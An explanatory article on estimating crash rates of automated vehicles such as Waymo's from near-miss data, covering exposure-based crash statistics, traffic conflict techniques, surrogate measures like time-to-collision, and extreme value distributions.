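# Estimating crash rates of automated vehicles from near-misses with extreme value theory

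## Why estimate crash rates from near-misses instead of counting crashes?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a set of observations, and with values more extreme than any yet observed. Road-safety researchers use it to estimate how often vehicles crash from records of near-misses, which they call traffic conflicts. These are encounters that would have ended in a crash if nobody had changed speed or direction. Near-misses are more common than crashes, so a short period of observation can record many near-misses and no crashes. Engineers have also applied the method to automated vehicles, whose developers want to know a new system's crash rate before it has driven far enough to have many crashes. People who try to predict rare harmful behaviour in other AI systems from milder behaviour in tests face a similar difficulty.

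### Crash rates and exposure

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the exposure, which is the amount of driving, time or encounters in which they were counted. Federal records list 797 crashes in six months for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, as Infobae reported in *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Nobody can judge that number without knowing how far the cars drove and how severe the crashes were. Waymo estimates on its safety page that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

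Other operators must report their crashes to the regulator but not their mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reviewed the reports for 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company without the mileage.

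Even when the mileage is known, a crash rate can mislead because it may count either crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is half a crash per 100 miles driven, yet each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo, which gives this example, counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a company logs the miles of its own fleet and not those of the other car. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

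"Automated vehicle" is also a loose term. Driver assistance, Level 2 on the scale of the engineering society SAE International, needs a driver who watches the road throughout; IIHS gives General Motors' SuperCruise and Ford's BlueCruise as examples. Level 3 systems need no constant supervision, but somebody must sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle such as Waymo's does all the driving under certain conditions with no human fallback. Level 5 vehicles, which would do so under all conditions, do not yet exist. Under driver assistance, a crash record reflects both the system and the driver, so a poor system can have a good record if its driver prevents the crashes it would have caused.

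### The price of counting

Suppose a fleet's crashes follow a Poisson process, in which every mile has the same small chance λ of a crash, regardless of earlier miles. Over m miles, the expected number of crashes is λm, and the probability of none is e^(−λm).

Now suppose the fleet has driven m miles without a crash. The true rate could still be well above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. At 95% confidence, an analyst rules out every rate that would give less than a 5% chance of zero crashes in m miles. The highest remaining rate solves e^(−λm) = 0.05, so λm = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. Zero crashes in m miles therefore shows only that the rate is below about 3/m. For a million miles, that limit is nearly three crashes per million miles, and any crash would raise it.

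Kalra and Paddock (2016), of RAND, applied this to deaths in *Driving to Safety*. They treat each mile as a trial that the vehicle passes with probability R. The confidence from n miles without failure is C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln R. At failure rates this low, the answer is the same as the Poisson one. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, an automated fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance. If the fleet has one death, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.74 and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

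Measuring the rate costs far more than bounding it. The relative error of a counted rate depends only on the number of events, x, and at 95% confidence it is roughly 1.96/√x. To know a rate to within 20%, one needs (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 events, whatever they are. For deaths at the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. The distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated fall steeply as the event becomes more common:

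| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

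A later paper, *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters little here because the 275 million figure uses no normal approximation, and the figures in the billions correspond to dozens of deaths, where the approximation is tolerable. A more serious problem is that the human fatality rate used as a benchmark changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and better vehicle design could lower it further.

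These calculations also assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, a condition the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini stated in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). But developers of automated vehicles routinely change the software. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) notes that changing most modules of a driving system in principle means repeating the whole road validation.

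In practice a new release has much in common with the old one, so the old miles remain partly informative. But the Poisson formula has no term for how much they should count, and an update that fixes one fault can introduce another. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases, arguing that splitting them would reduce statistical power and that researchers have long pooled different versions of safety equipment. That is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but less helpful for deciding whether to ship the next version. Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, according to the June update by Waymo (2026), and it grew by about 50 million in the following quarter. A release that drove for that whole quarter without a death would have shown only that its death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, a bound more than five times the human figure.

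### How far counting has come

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Its published differences imply that Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, about 80 airbag crashes instead of 437, and about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death instead of 58.

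For injury and airbag crashes, these counts are large enough to settle the comparison with the average local driver. By the square-root rule, 183 events fix a rate to within about 15%, and 80 events to within about 22%, while the human rate is more than five times as high. Only three serious crashes were counted, and an exact Poisson interval around that count runs from roughly 0.6 to 8.8. The whole interval is far below 58, so the rate is almost certainly lower than the human one, but how much lower is uncertain by a factor of fourteen. The count may also be incomplete, since Waymo marks a case as unknown when it cannot obtain the police report in time.

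Splitting the data by city or crash type can leave too few crashes to show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, and lists both as a 100% reduction. In Los Angeles it had driven 67.1 million miles, so the 3/m rule gives an upper bound of 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta it had driven only 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35 against a benchmark of 0.22, so its rate there could still be higher than the human one. The data on head-on crashes are also inconclusive, even across all five areas. Waymo had 9 with an airbag deployment, where human drivers would have had 13.

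Deaths remain out of reach. Waymo does not report them as a separate outcome because, by its own account, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The 271.3 million miles fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and even if nobody had died on any of them, the bound would sit at 1.10 per 100 million miles, level with the national average of 2013. (The match is rough anyway, since the national figure includes freeways and Waymo's comparison leaves them out.)

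Driving enough miles is less of an obstacle than it was in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo's fleet of nearly 4,000 vehicles would cover that distance in about 16 months. Estimating a death rate with reasonable precision requires 8.8 billion miles, which would still take Waymo about 43 years at that pace, or less if its fleet keeps growing.

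Waymo is judging its own product here, so outside checks matter. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is peer-reviewed and covers 56.7 million miles, but it was written mostly by Waymo researchers. IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, coded the crash reports itself and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Its result is based on 64 crashes and varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

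The choice of benchmark is more open to dispute. Infobae cites critics who say that comparing a car full of costly sensors with the average human fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. In response, Waymo cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re, done in collaboration with Waymo, that found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no passengers to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag deployments is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty seats probably explain little of the injury reduction.

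### Measuring closeness

All of these counts came after the cars were already on the road. That is tolerable if the crash rate turns out to be low, but a regulator or developer who needs the rate beforehand must estimate it from something other than crashes. Kalra and Paddock ended by calling for such methods, including simulation, scenario tests and accelerated testing. Vaicenavicius and colleagues doubt that anyone can show that a simulation is realistic enough, and propose splitting the rare event into more common ones. In their example, a car meets fewer than one stationary obstacle per 100 kilometres and fails to detect fewer than one in 1,000 in time to brake, so it has fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. This works if engineers can list the ways a crash can happen, which is easy for a straight, empty road and much harder for a city.

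Road-safety researchers can estimate crash rates from near-misses in the same way that engineers estimate the risk of rare floods. Suppose an engineer has ten years of tide records and must build a sea wall that the water will top only once in a thousand years. She takes the highest tides on record, fits a curve to how quickly higher levels become rarer, and extends the curve to the top of the wall. Similarly, researchers measure how close each near-miss came to a crash (in seconds to spare, for instance), fit an extreme value distribution to the closest ones, and extend its tail to the point of collision.

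Estimating a rate from near-misses can take far fewer miles than counting crashes. If near-misses of some chosen closeness happened once every 10,000 miles, a fleet would collect 96 of them in under a million miles, which Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would drive in 16 days. That would be enough to estimate the near-miss rate to within 20%, but estimating the crash rate from it requires two assumptions, and more driving does not make either of them true.

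One assumption is that near-misses and crashes lie on a single scale, so that a crash is a near-miss whose margin has shrunk to zero. Tides and storm surges lie on one scale in this sense, but a tsunami is caused by an earthquake, so no record of tides, however long, holds any information about how often one will top a sea wall. Similarly, a driver who has fallen asleep or a perception system that never detects a pedestrian can lead straight to a collision, without adding to the near-misses in which someone noticed the danger and avoided it.

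The other assumption is that the fitted tail still holds beyond the data. Two curves can fit ten years of tide records equally well and still give very different estimates of the thousand-year flood, and no one can tell from those records which is right. For near-misses, the uncertain part of the curve is the last stretch before contact, where observations are fewest. For human traffic, researchers can at least compare an extrapolated crash rate with the rate from decades of police records.

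## What counts as a near-miss, and how is its closeness to a crash measured?

Researchers need a rule for what counts as a near-miss and a measure of how close each one came to a crash to put near-misses and crashes on a single scale. The earliest studies had only the rule. Observers stood at a junction and counted near-misses, and analysts multiplied the count by a fixed number of crashes per near-miss. Such measures became common later, once cameras and computers could track every vehicle.

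### From brake lights to tracked vehicles

In *Traffic conflict characteristics*, Perkins and Harris (1968) of General Motors described more than twenty kinds of impending crash that an observer beside a junction could count. The observer recognised them by evasive action, either brake lights coming on or a car changing lane. Several American highway agencies adopted the method, including Kentucky's in 1972. But brake lights are a crude sign of danger, because cautious drivers brake when nothing threatens them and a driver who never sees the other car does not brake.

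In 1977, researchers meeting in Oslo agreed to define a traffic conflict by the risk of collision if nobody changes course, rather than by whether anyone takes evasive action. This definition depends on where the road users were heading, which can be calculated from their positions and speeds.

The definition does not distinguish a slight near-miss from a serious one. According to Baguley, of Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory, observers there began grading near-misses by eye in 1971. They used five grades, revised them in 1977 because many events seemed to fall between grades 2 and 3, and later dropped the lowest grade because it correlated poorly with crashes.

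Christer Hydén and his colleagues at Lund University graded near-misses by estimated time and speed. Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018) describe the procedure in the observers' manual, *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*. When a road user first brakes or swerves, the observer estimates that person's speed and distance from the point where the collision would have happened. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the Time-to-Accident. A driver who brakes at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 15 metres from that point, has a Time-to-Accident of 1.5 seconds. A chart combines the time and the speed into a severity level, and near-misses above level 26 count as serious. At a given Time-to-Accident, a higher speed means a higher level, because the driver needs longer to stop and a crash would do more harm.

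Hydén drew traffic as a pyramid, with ordinary encounters at the base, near-misses of increasing severity above them, and crashes at the tip, with fatal ones at the very top. If researchers knew how quickly the pyramid narrows, they could calculate the number of crashes from the number of near-misses. But the shape varies from place to place. *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?* (Borsos, Farah and colleagues, 2020) describes how Åse Svensson watched drivers and pedestrians at junctions with and without signals and proposed a diamond instead. At a given site, most encounters on a collision course were of moderate severity, and fewer were mild. Two junctions with the same number of mild encounters can therefore have quite different numbers of crashes.

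Observers using the Swedish technique train for a week, work in shifts of one or two hours, and need periodic recalibration against one another. Around 2000, 30 hours of observation at a site gave enough serious near-misses for an analysis, but by 2017 researchers found 75 to 80 hours barely sufficient. Laureshyn and Várhelyi attribute the increase to safer roads, which have fewer near-misses as well as fewer crashes.

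Trained observers agreed well with one another, but that doesn't show that they were right. In a thesis from Nottingham, *The development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, the best observers had an overall reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. *The traffic conflict technique* reports an experiment in which two groups rated the severity of filmed near-misses, each person rating every film three times. The correlations between raters, and between one rater's repeated scores, ran from 0.82 to 0.99, but the correlations between the ratings and an objective measure of severity were only 0.43 to 0.66. The raters evidently shared an idea of what looks dangerous that differed from the objective measure. They may have been partly right, since a person can notice a driver's inattention, which a calculation from distance and speed leaves out.

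The technique became less popular after the early 1990s because observers were expensive, but automated video analysis revived it. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews the sensors now in use. Cameras are cheap, but software has to infer distance from a flat image, which is harder in darkness or glare. LiDAR measures distance directly with laser pulses, up to about 100 metres for one common roadside unit, but rain, fog and snow scatter the pulses. Drones can film a junction from above but cannot stay up for long. Researchers have also mounted LiDAR on moving vehicles. Automated vehicles already carry such sensors, so they can record their own near-misses wherever they drive.

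Software that tracks vehicles from sensor data can lose a car behind a truck or confuse two cars, creating a false near-miss or hiding a real one. Small errors in position also matter most in the closest encounters. If two cars are closing at 5 m/s, an error of half a metre changes the calculated time to collision by 0.1 seconds. That is 2% of the total when the cars are five seconds from colliding, but 20% when they are half a second away.

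### Crashes per conflict

The oldest way to turn near-misses into a crash estimate is to multiply:

A = C × R

Here C is the number of near-misses per day at a junction, R is the number of crashes per near-miss at similar junctions (the crashes-per-conflict ratio), and A is the expected number of crashes per day. Analysts calculate R from junctions with both a near-miss count and a crash record.

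Researchers disagreed about whether this works. Oppe (1977), of the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, asked in Oslo whether many near-misses predict future crashes better than a few past crashes do. Williams (1981) questioned the technique's validity, but Hydén, Gårder and Linderholm (1982) held in *An Updating of the Use and Further Development of the Traffic Conflicts* that once researchers have established the ratios, a near-miss study gives the actual crash risk with a known uncertainty.

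A detailed test appeared in the Federal Highway Administration's *Relationships Between Traffic Conflicts and Accidents* (1985). Migletz, Glauz and Bauer, of the Midwest Research Institute, sent observers to 46 junctions around Kansas City for four weekdays each in the summer of 1982. They compared the counts with three years of crash reports. The junctions had 1,292 crashes in that time, but only 319 were of a kind that the observers could have seen coming, on a dry road and in the hours and on the days of observation. That left about seven crashes per junction, spread over a dozen types. Severe near-misses, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, were too rare to use, so the ratios cover near-misses of every severity:

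| Type of near-miss | Junctions | Crashes per million near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles travelling in the same direction | Signals, high traffic | 1.4 |
| | Signals, medium traffic | 2.7 |
| Car slowing to turn left, with another behind it | No signals, medium traffic | 15 |
| Car turning left across oncoming traffic | Signals, high traffic | 671 |
| | Signals, medium traffic | 185 |
| | No signals, medium traffic | 212 |
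| Car driving straight across another's path | No signals, medium traffic | 735 |
| | No signals, low traffic | 489 |

The ratio of crashes to near-misses thus varies several hundredfold between types. At junctions with signals, a car crosses another's path only if somebody runs a red light, and the researchers estimate roughly 10,000 crashes per million near-misses of this type. They also roughly estimate that a driver has a same-direction near-miss at one junction in 20 and a red-light near-miss at one signalled junction in 10,000. Yet the chance of a crash is similar for both types, about one per million or two million junctions. A total count of near-misses therefore consists almost entirely of the type least likely to end in a crash, and a single ratio for all near-misses would be useless wherever the mix of types changes.

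To test the method, the researchers set aside eight junctions, calculated the ratios from the others, and estimated how many crashes the eight would have in 1982. The estimate from near-misses was 18.20, the estimate from the previous three years' crash records was 19.64, and the actual number was 20. The near-miss estimates were less accurate for single junctions. More than half of the 20 crashes involved left turns at two busy junctions on 75th Street. At Holmes and 75th, the estimate was 3.88 left-turn crashes a year, but there were 34 in the four years from 1979 to 1982, more than twice as many. At Troost and 75th, the estimate was 6.51 a year, but there were 12 in the same four years, fewer than half as many. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The ratio differed between two junctions of the same class, perhaps partly because Holmes and 75th had no left-turn lanes, and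 the two errors happened to cancel in the total.

The report also concluded that near-misses give estimates about as precise as those from past crashes. It calculated the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard deviation) as

Var(A) = Var(C)Var(R) + C²Var(R) + R²Var(C)

so that uncertainty about the count and uncertainty about the ratio both contribute. But Var(R) here is the variance of the average ratio for a class of junctions. It leaves out how far a single junction may depart from that average, which was the problem on 75th Street. For past crashes, by contrast, the report used the spread of three yearly counts, which is √3 times the standard error of their average. Both choices make near-misses look better in the comparison than they should.

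An analyst can combine the estimate from near-misses with the estimate from past crashes, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. At one junction without signals, the estimates were 1.42 crashes a year from near-misses and 1.67 from past crashes, each with a variance of about 1.3. The weighted average was 1.54, with a variance of 0.65. The true variance is probably larger, for the reason just given, but near-misses still add information where the crash record is short.

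Part of the dispute came from judging near-misses by how well they correlate with crashes. In Kansas City, only three of the eight correlations were statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level, and two were negative. But a weak correlation does not show that the estimates are bad, because crash counts are small and vary by chance. Suppose the true expected number of crashes averages 2 across a set of junctions, with a variance of 1 between them. If crashes follow a Poisson process, chance adds a variance of 2 to the recorded counts, for a total of 3. Even a perfect estimate of every junction's true rate would then correlate with the counts at only √(1/3) ≈ 0.58. A strong correlation does not show that the estimates are good either, because correlation does not measure calibration, the agreement between estimated and actual rates. If every estimate were ten times too high, the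 correlation would be unchanged.

Hauer and Gårder (1986), in *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, proposed measuring how precisely near-misses estimate the expected number of crashes. They worked out the statistics for doing this, which also gave researchers a way to compare the many versions of the technique.

Studies continued to find correlations between near-misses and crashes, some of them high. The Nottingham thesis found a rank correlation of 0.79 between near-misses per vehicle and crashes per vehicle at its T-junctions, after excluding rear-end near-misses, which were numerous and led to few reported injuries. Borsos and colleagues cite work at signalled junctions in which near-misses accounted for 70% to 77% of the variation in crashes, but they call the overall evidence inconclusive because other studies found no relationship. The Swedish manual states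 that observers can convert serious near-misses into expected crashes with reasonable accuracy, but it also lists the inaccuracy of this conversion among the technique's drawbacks.

A more basic limitation of the ratio R is that it comes from crash records, so nobody can calculate it for a new kind of vehicle that has hardly crashed. Using human drivers' R would mean assuming that the same share of an automated vehicle's near-misses become crashes, and that share is much of what a developer wants to find out. A method that uses both the number of near-misses and how close each one came to a crash doesn't need R, but it needs a good measure of closeness.

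### Measures of closeness

Road-safety researchers call such a number a surrogate measure, because it stands in for crashes, while vehicle engineers call it a threat metric. In the table below, d is the gap between two vehicles and Δv is their closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. The crash boundary is the value of the measure at which a crash happens or becomes unavoidable.

| Measure | Formula | Crash boundary | What it misses |
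|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | d / Δv | 0 seconds | Encounters with no collision course; how hard a driver must brake |
| Two-dimensional TTC | Shortest time after which the two outlines touch, if each keeps its present speed and direction | 0 seconds | Paths that miss by a few centimetres; turns not yet begun |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | Time the second road user arrives at a spot − time the first one leaves it | 0 seconds | Crashes that somebody avoided by stopping |
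| T2 | Second road user's distance to the spot where the paths cross / that road user's speed | 0 seconds | How hard a driver must brake; whether the driver chose the small margin |
| Required deceleration | Δv² / (2d) | The braking available | Escape by steering; the driver's reaction time |
| Brake threat number (BTN) | Required deceleration / braking available | 1 | Escape by steering; the driver's reaction time |

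Hayward defined time-to-collision (TTC) in 1972 as the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present course and speed. It changes throughout an encounter, and researchers usually record the lowest value. For the Swedish Time-to-Accident, observers instead take the value when evasive action starts. If a driver starts braking with two seconds left, the Time-to-Accident is two seconds, but the TTC may still fall to one second or less before the car has slowed enough.

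TTC is calculated as if speeds stay constant, so it can fail to reflect a dangerous situation that has not yet developed. Two cars travelling at the same speed five metres apart on a motorway have a closing speed of zero, so their TTC is infinite and their BTN is zero. Both numbers change abruptly if the car in front brakes. Some researchers use a modified TTC that includes acceleration, which helps once braking has begun.

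The simple TTC formula also assumes that one vehicle follows another along a line. Suppose two cars drive side by side at equal speed, one metre apart, and one drifts towards the other at half a metre per second. They will touch in two seconds, but neither is gaining on the other along the road, so the one-dimensional TTC is undefined. Researchers introduced two-dimensional TTC for such cases and for crossing paths. They treat each vehicle as a shape on a map, move both shapes forward at their current velocities, and find when they first touch.

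The one-dimensional formula is even less useful where traffic ignores lanes. *Defining Traffic Conflict in Nonlane-Based Traffic Conditions* (2024) used video from four T-junctions in India, where vehicles interact sideways as well as lengthways. It added the sideways gap to the ordinary TTC as a second measure, and a statistical model using both assessed crash risk significantly better.

PET needs no assumption about what the road users would have done, because an observer times what they did. If a car leaves a crossing point at 12.0 seconds and a cyclist reaches it at 13.2 seconds, the PET is 1.2 seconds. PET suits crossing paths, and Salah and colleagues recommend it for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists too. But nobody knows the PET until the encounter is over, so it cannot be used to warn a driver. It can also be misleadingly large after a near-collision. If the cyclist brakes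 hard, stops just short of the car and sets off again after five seconds, the PET is more than five seconds.

T2 links TTC to PET. It is the time that the later road user needs to reach the point where the paths cross. T2 equals the TTC if the two are on a collision course, but it also exists if they are not. Suppose a left-turning car will clear the crossing point in 1.0 second and an oncoming car will reach it in 1.8 seconds. They will miss each other, so there is no TTC, but T2 is 1.8 seconds. When the turning car leaves the point one second later, T2 has fallen to its final value of 0.8 seconds, which is the PET.

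Required deceleration expresses closeness as the braking needed to avoid a crash. If a driver brakes at a constant rate a behind a car that holds its speed, the closing speed reaches zero after Δv/a seconds, and the gap shrinks by Δv²/(2a) in that time. The driver just avoids a crash if this equals the gap d, which gives a = Δv²/(2d). Since d is the closing speed times the TTC, the formula is the same as

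a = Δv / (2 × TTC)

so for any given TTC, a driver who is closing twice as fast must brake twice as hard.

A car closing at 10 m/s on a car 30 metres ahead has a TTC of 3 seconds, and so does a car closing at 2 m/s on a car 6 metres ahead. To avoid a crash, the first car must brake at 10²/60 = 1.67 m/s² and the second at 2²/12 = 0.33 m/s². If the tyres and road allow 8 m/s², their BTNs are about 0.21 and 0.04, so the first car needs five times as large a share of its available braking.

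The difference grows more important as the cars get closer. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s², BTN reaches 1 for the faster car when the gap is 6.25 metres, 0.625 seconds before impact. For the slower car, it reaches 1 at 25 centimetres, 0.125 seconds before impact. At a TTC of half a second, braking can therefore no longer prevent a crash for the faster car, but easily can for the slower one. Without any braking, the faster car would also crash more severely, hitting at 36 km/h rather than at little more than walking pace.

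### What extrapolation demands of a measure

Any reasonable rule will do for counting near-misses, provided that observers apply it consistently. Extending a curve from near-misses to crashes also requires a measure that is continuous, has a definite value at which a crash occurs, and indicates the same danger at a given value in every situation.

The analyst needs a continuous scale to see how quickly near-misses become rarer as they get closer to a crash. Five grades of severity are too coarse for that, and nobody can say how many steps lie between grade 5 and a crash. TTC is continuous while two vehicles are on a collision course but is undefined otherwise. For example, two cars on crossing paths may be 1.5 seconds from touching, but if one were a few centimetres further back, they would miss and have no TTC. T2 changes smoothly between these cases.

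The crash boundary is the point to which the analyst extends the curve, so an error in the boundary causes an error in the estimated crash rate. For TTC, PET and T2, the boundary is zero by definition. Required deceleration has no fixed boundary, because the available braking depends on the tyres and the road. BTN divides required deceleration by the available braking, so its boundary is fixed at 1, but the analyst must still find out how much braking is available. If a wet road allowed braking of 4 m/s² instead of 8, the faster car in the example would have a BTN of 0.42 instead of 0.21. Vehicles are touching at a TTC of zero, but at a BTN of 1 they have not yet met and one driver may still steer clear. Unless the analyst allows for steering, an estimate based on BTN will include some crashes that never happen.

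Near-misses with the same measured closeness need to be equally dangerous because the analyst fits one curve to all of them. If most of the low TTCs at a junction come from cars creeping forward in a queue, the curve mainly describes how closely drivers approach one another at walking pace. Extending it to zero then provides little information about the fast encounters that injure people. BTN handles this better than TTC because it takes closing speed into account, but a BTN of 0.5 is still far more dangerous if the driver is looking at a phone. Salah and colleagues conclude that no single measure is valid for every kind of encounter.

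Borsos and colleagues compared TTC and T2 on the same traffic. They used two days of video, recorded from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. at a signalled junction in Minsk, and studied the 792 encounters in which a car turned left in front of an oncoming one. They included PET only as the last value of T2 and did not fit a separate curve to it. The video contained no crashes, but city records listed five crashes of this type in the previous 11 years, or about one every 800 days.

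Continuity turned out to be a practical problem for TTC. Only 194 of the 792 encounters had one, largely because many turning cars had stopped to wait and so were not on a collision course. All 792 had a T2. Borsos and colleagues fitted one curve to the 48 encounters with a TTC below 4 seconds and another to the 130 with a T2 below 2 seconds, and extended both to zero:

| | TTC | T2 |
|---|---|---|
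| Encounters with a value | 194 | 792 |
| Encounters used for the curve | 48 | 130 |
| Estimated crashes per encounter used | 1 in 5,885 | 1 in 1,807 |
| Estimated time between crashes | 245 days | 28 days |
| Recorded time between crashes | about 800 days | about 800 days |

The TTC estimate was more than three times the recorded crash rate, and the T2 estimate was almost 29 times that rate. Underreporting may explain some of the excess, because all the recorded crashes involved only property damage, the kind that drivers most often fail to report. If the police heard of just one in three crashes, the TTC estimate would be about right, but it is hard to believe that they heard of only one in 29. A likelier explanation for the high T2 estimate is that small T2 values often reflect drivers who judged a gap correctly and passed just behind another car, without much danger.

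The ranking of the two measures is less certain than these figures suggest. Five crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one every 340 days to one every 2,500 days. The TTC curve is also very uncertain, and the 95% interval for its shape includes curves that end before they reach zero, which would mean such crashes never happen. When Borsos and colleagues used the other standard fitting method, both measures gave absurd estimates of one crash every one to five days.

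They nevertheless call the two measures transferable, meaning that analysts can use either with a suitable cut-off. In the other set of fits, near-misses with a T2 below 2.5 seconds had about the same estimated chance of becoming a crash as those with a TTC below 5 seconds. The same number of seconds therefore implies a different crash risk on each measure, and analysts who pool the two need to convert between them. The conversion here comes from one type of manoeuvre at one junction. Neither measure reflects how fast the cars were going, so Borsos and colleagues suggest adding a measure related to speed, and several research groups have fitted closeness and speed together for this reason.

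## How does extreme value theory turn near-misses into a crash rate?

Once researchers have a measure of closeness with a definite crash boundary, they can estimate how often encounters pass that boundary. They proceed in six steps:

1. Record many encounters and calculate the measure throughout each one.
2. Keep only the most extreme values.
3. If lower values mean more danger, as with TTC and PET, put a minus sign in front of each value, so that larger means closer to a crash.
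4. Fit an extreme value distribution to these values.
5. Calculate from the fitted distribution the probability of a value beyond the crash boundary.
6. Multiply that probability by the number of encounters or periods in the exposure of interest.

### Selecting the extremes

Analysts select extreme values in one of two ways. With block maxima, they divide the data into blocks and keep the most extreme value from each. A block may be one encounter or a fixed period, such as 15 minutes at a junction. With peaks over threshold, they keep every value beyond a chosen threshold.

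Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, used fixed periods. They filmed junctions with traffic signals in Indiana for eight hours each. They measured the PETs between vehicles on crossing paths by hand, frame by frame, because the image-detection software they tested was not accurate enough. They then divided each eight-hour recording into 32 blocks of 15 minutes and took the lowest PET from each block.

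The minus sign is needed because the standard formulas describe unusually large values. A PET of 0.8 seconds becomes −0.8 and a PET of 3 seconds becomes −3, so the closer encounter has the larger value. The crash boundary stays at zero. BTN needs no minus sign because it already rises towards its crash boundary of 1.

Orsini uses both the negated TTC and an alternative, the shifted reciprocal. The reciprocal 1/TTC also rises as vehicles get closer, but it is infinite at the moment of a crash, so the analyst adds a small constant to the TTC before dividing. The shifted reciprocal stretches the scale near the crash boundary, so a curve fitted to it can give a different crash estimate from one fitted to the negated TTC for the same encounters.

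### The two distributions

Suppose a single value is at or below z with probability F(z). The largest of n independent values is at or below z only if all of them are, which has probability F(z)ⁿ. Analysts would need no further theory if they knew F exactly, but they have to estimate it, and raising the estimate to a high power magnifies any error. With n = 1,000, F(z)ⁿ is 0.37 if F(z) is 0.999, but 0.14 if F(z) is 0.998.

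The extremal types theorem gets around this. It concerns the largest of n values, rescaled to allow for the growth of n. If its distribution settles down as n increases, the limit belongs to one family, whatever F was. The theorem does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages, which tend towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of the single values. The family is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

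G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

G(z) is the probability that the maximum of a block is at or below z. The location μ sets where the maxima lie, with about 63% of them above it. The scale σ > 0 sets how widely they spread, and the shape ξ sets how fast the tail thins out. The formula applies wherever the expression in square brackets is positive. When ξ = 0, G is defined by its limit as ξ approaches 0, the Gumbel distribution G(z) = exp{−exp[−(z − μ)/σ]}.

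If ξ is negative, no value can exceed μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail has no upper limit but thins out exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail thins out more slowly, as a power of z, so values far beyond the data are much more likely.

For peaks over threshold, the same theory leads to the generalized Pareto distribution. Let u be the threshold and y the amount by which a value exceeds it. For a high enough threshold, the probability that the excess is at most y is approximately

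H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV distribution for the same data, and the scale is σᵤ = σ + ξ(u − μ). If the share of encounters beyond the threshold is ζ and the crash boundary is c, the probability of a crash per encounter is

p = ζ × [1 + ξ(c − u)/σᵤ]^(−1/ξ)

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 encounters have a BTN above 0.5, with σᵤ = 0.08 and ξ = 0. The bracket becomes exp(−(1 − 0.5)/0.08) = exp(−6.25) ≈ 0.00193, so the estimate is 200 × 0.00193 ≈ 0.39 crashes in 10,000 encounters. If the vehicles drove 50,000 km to collect those encounters, the estimated rate is about one crash per 130,000 km.

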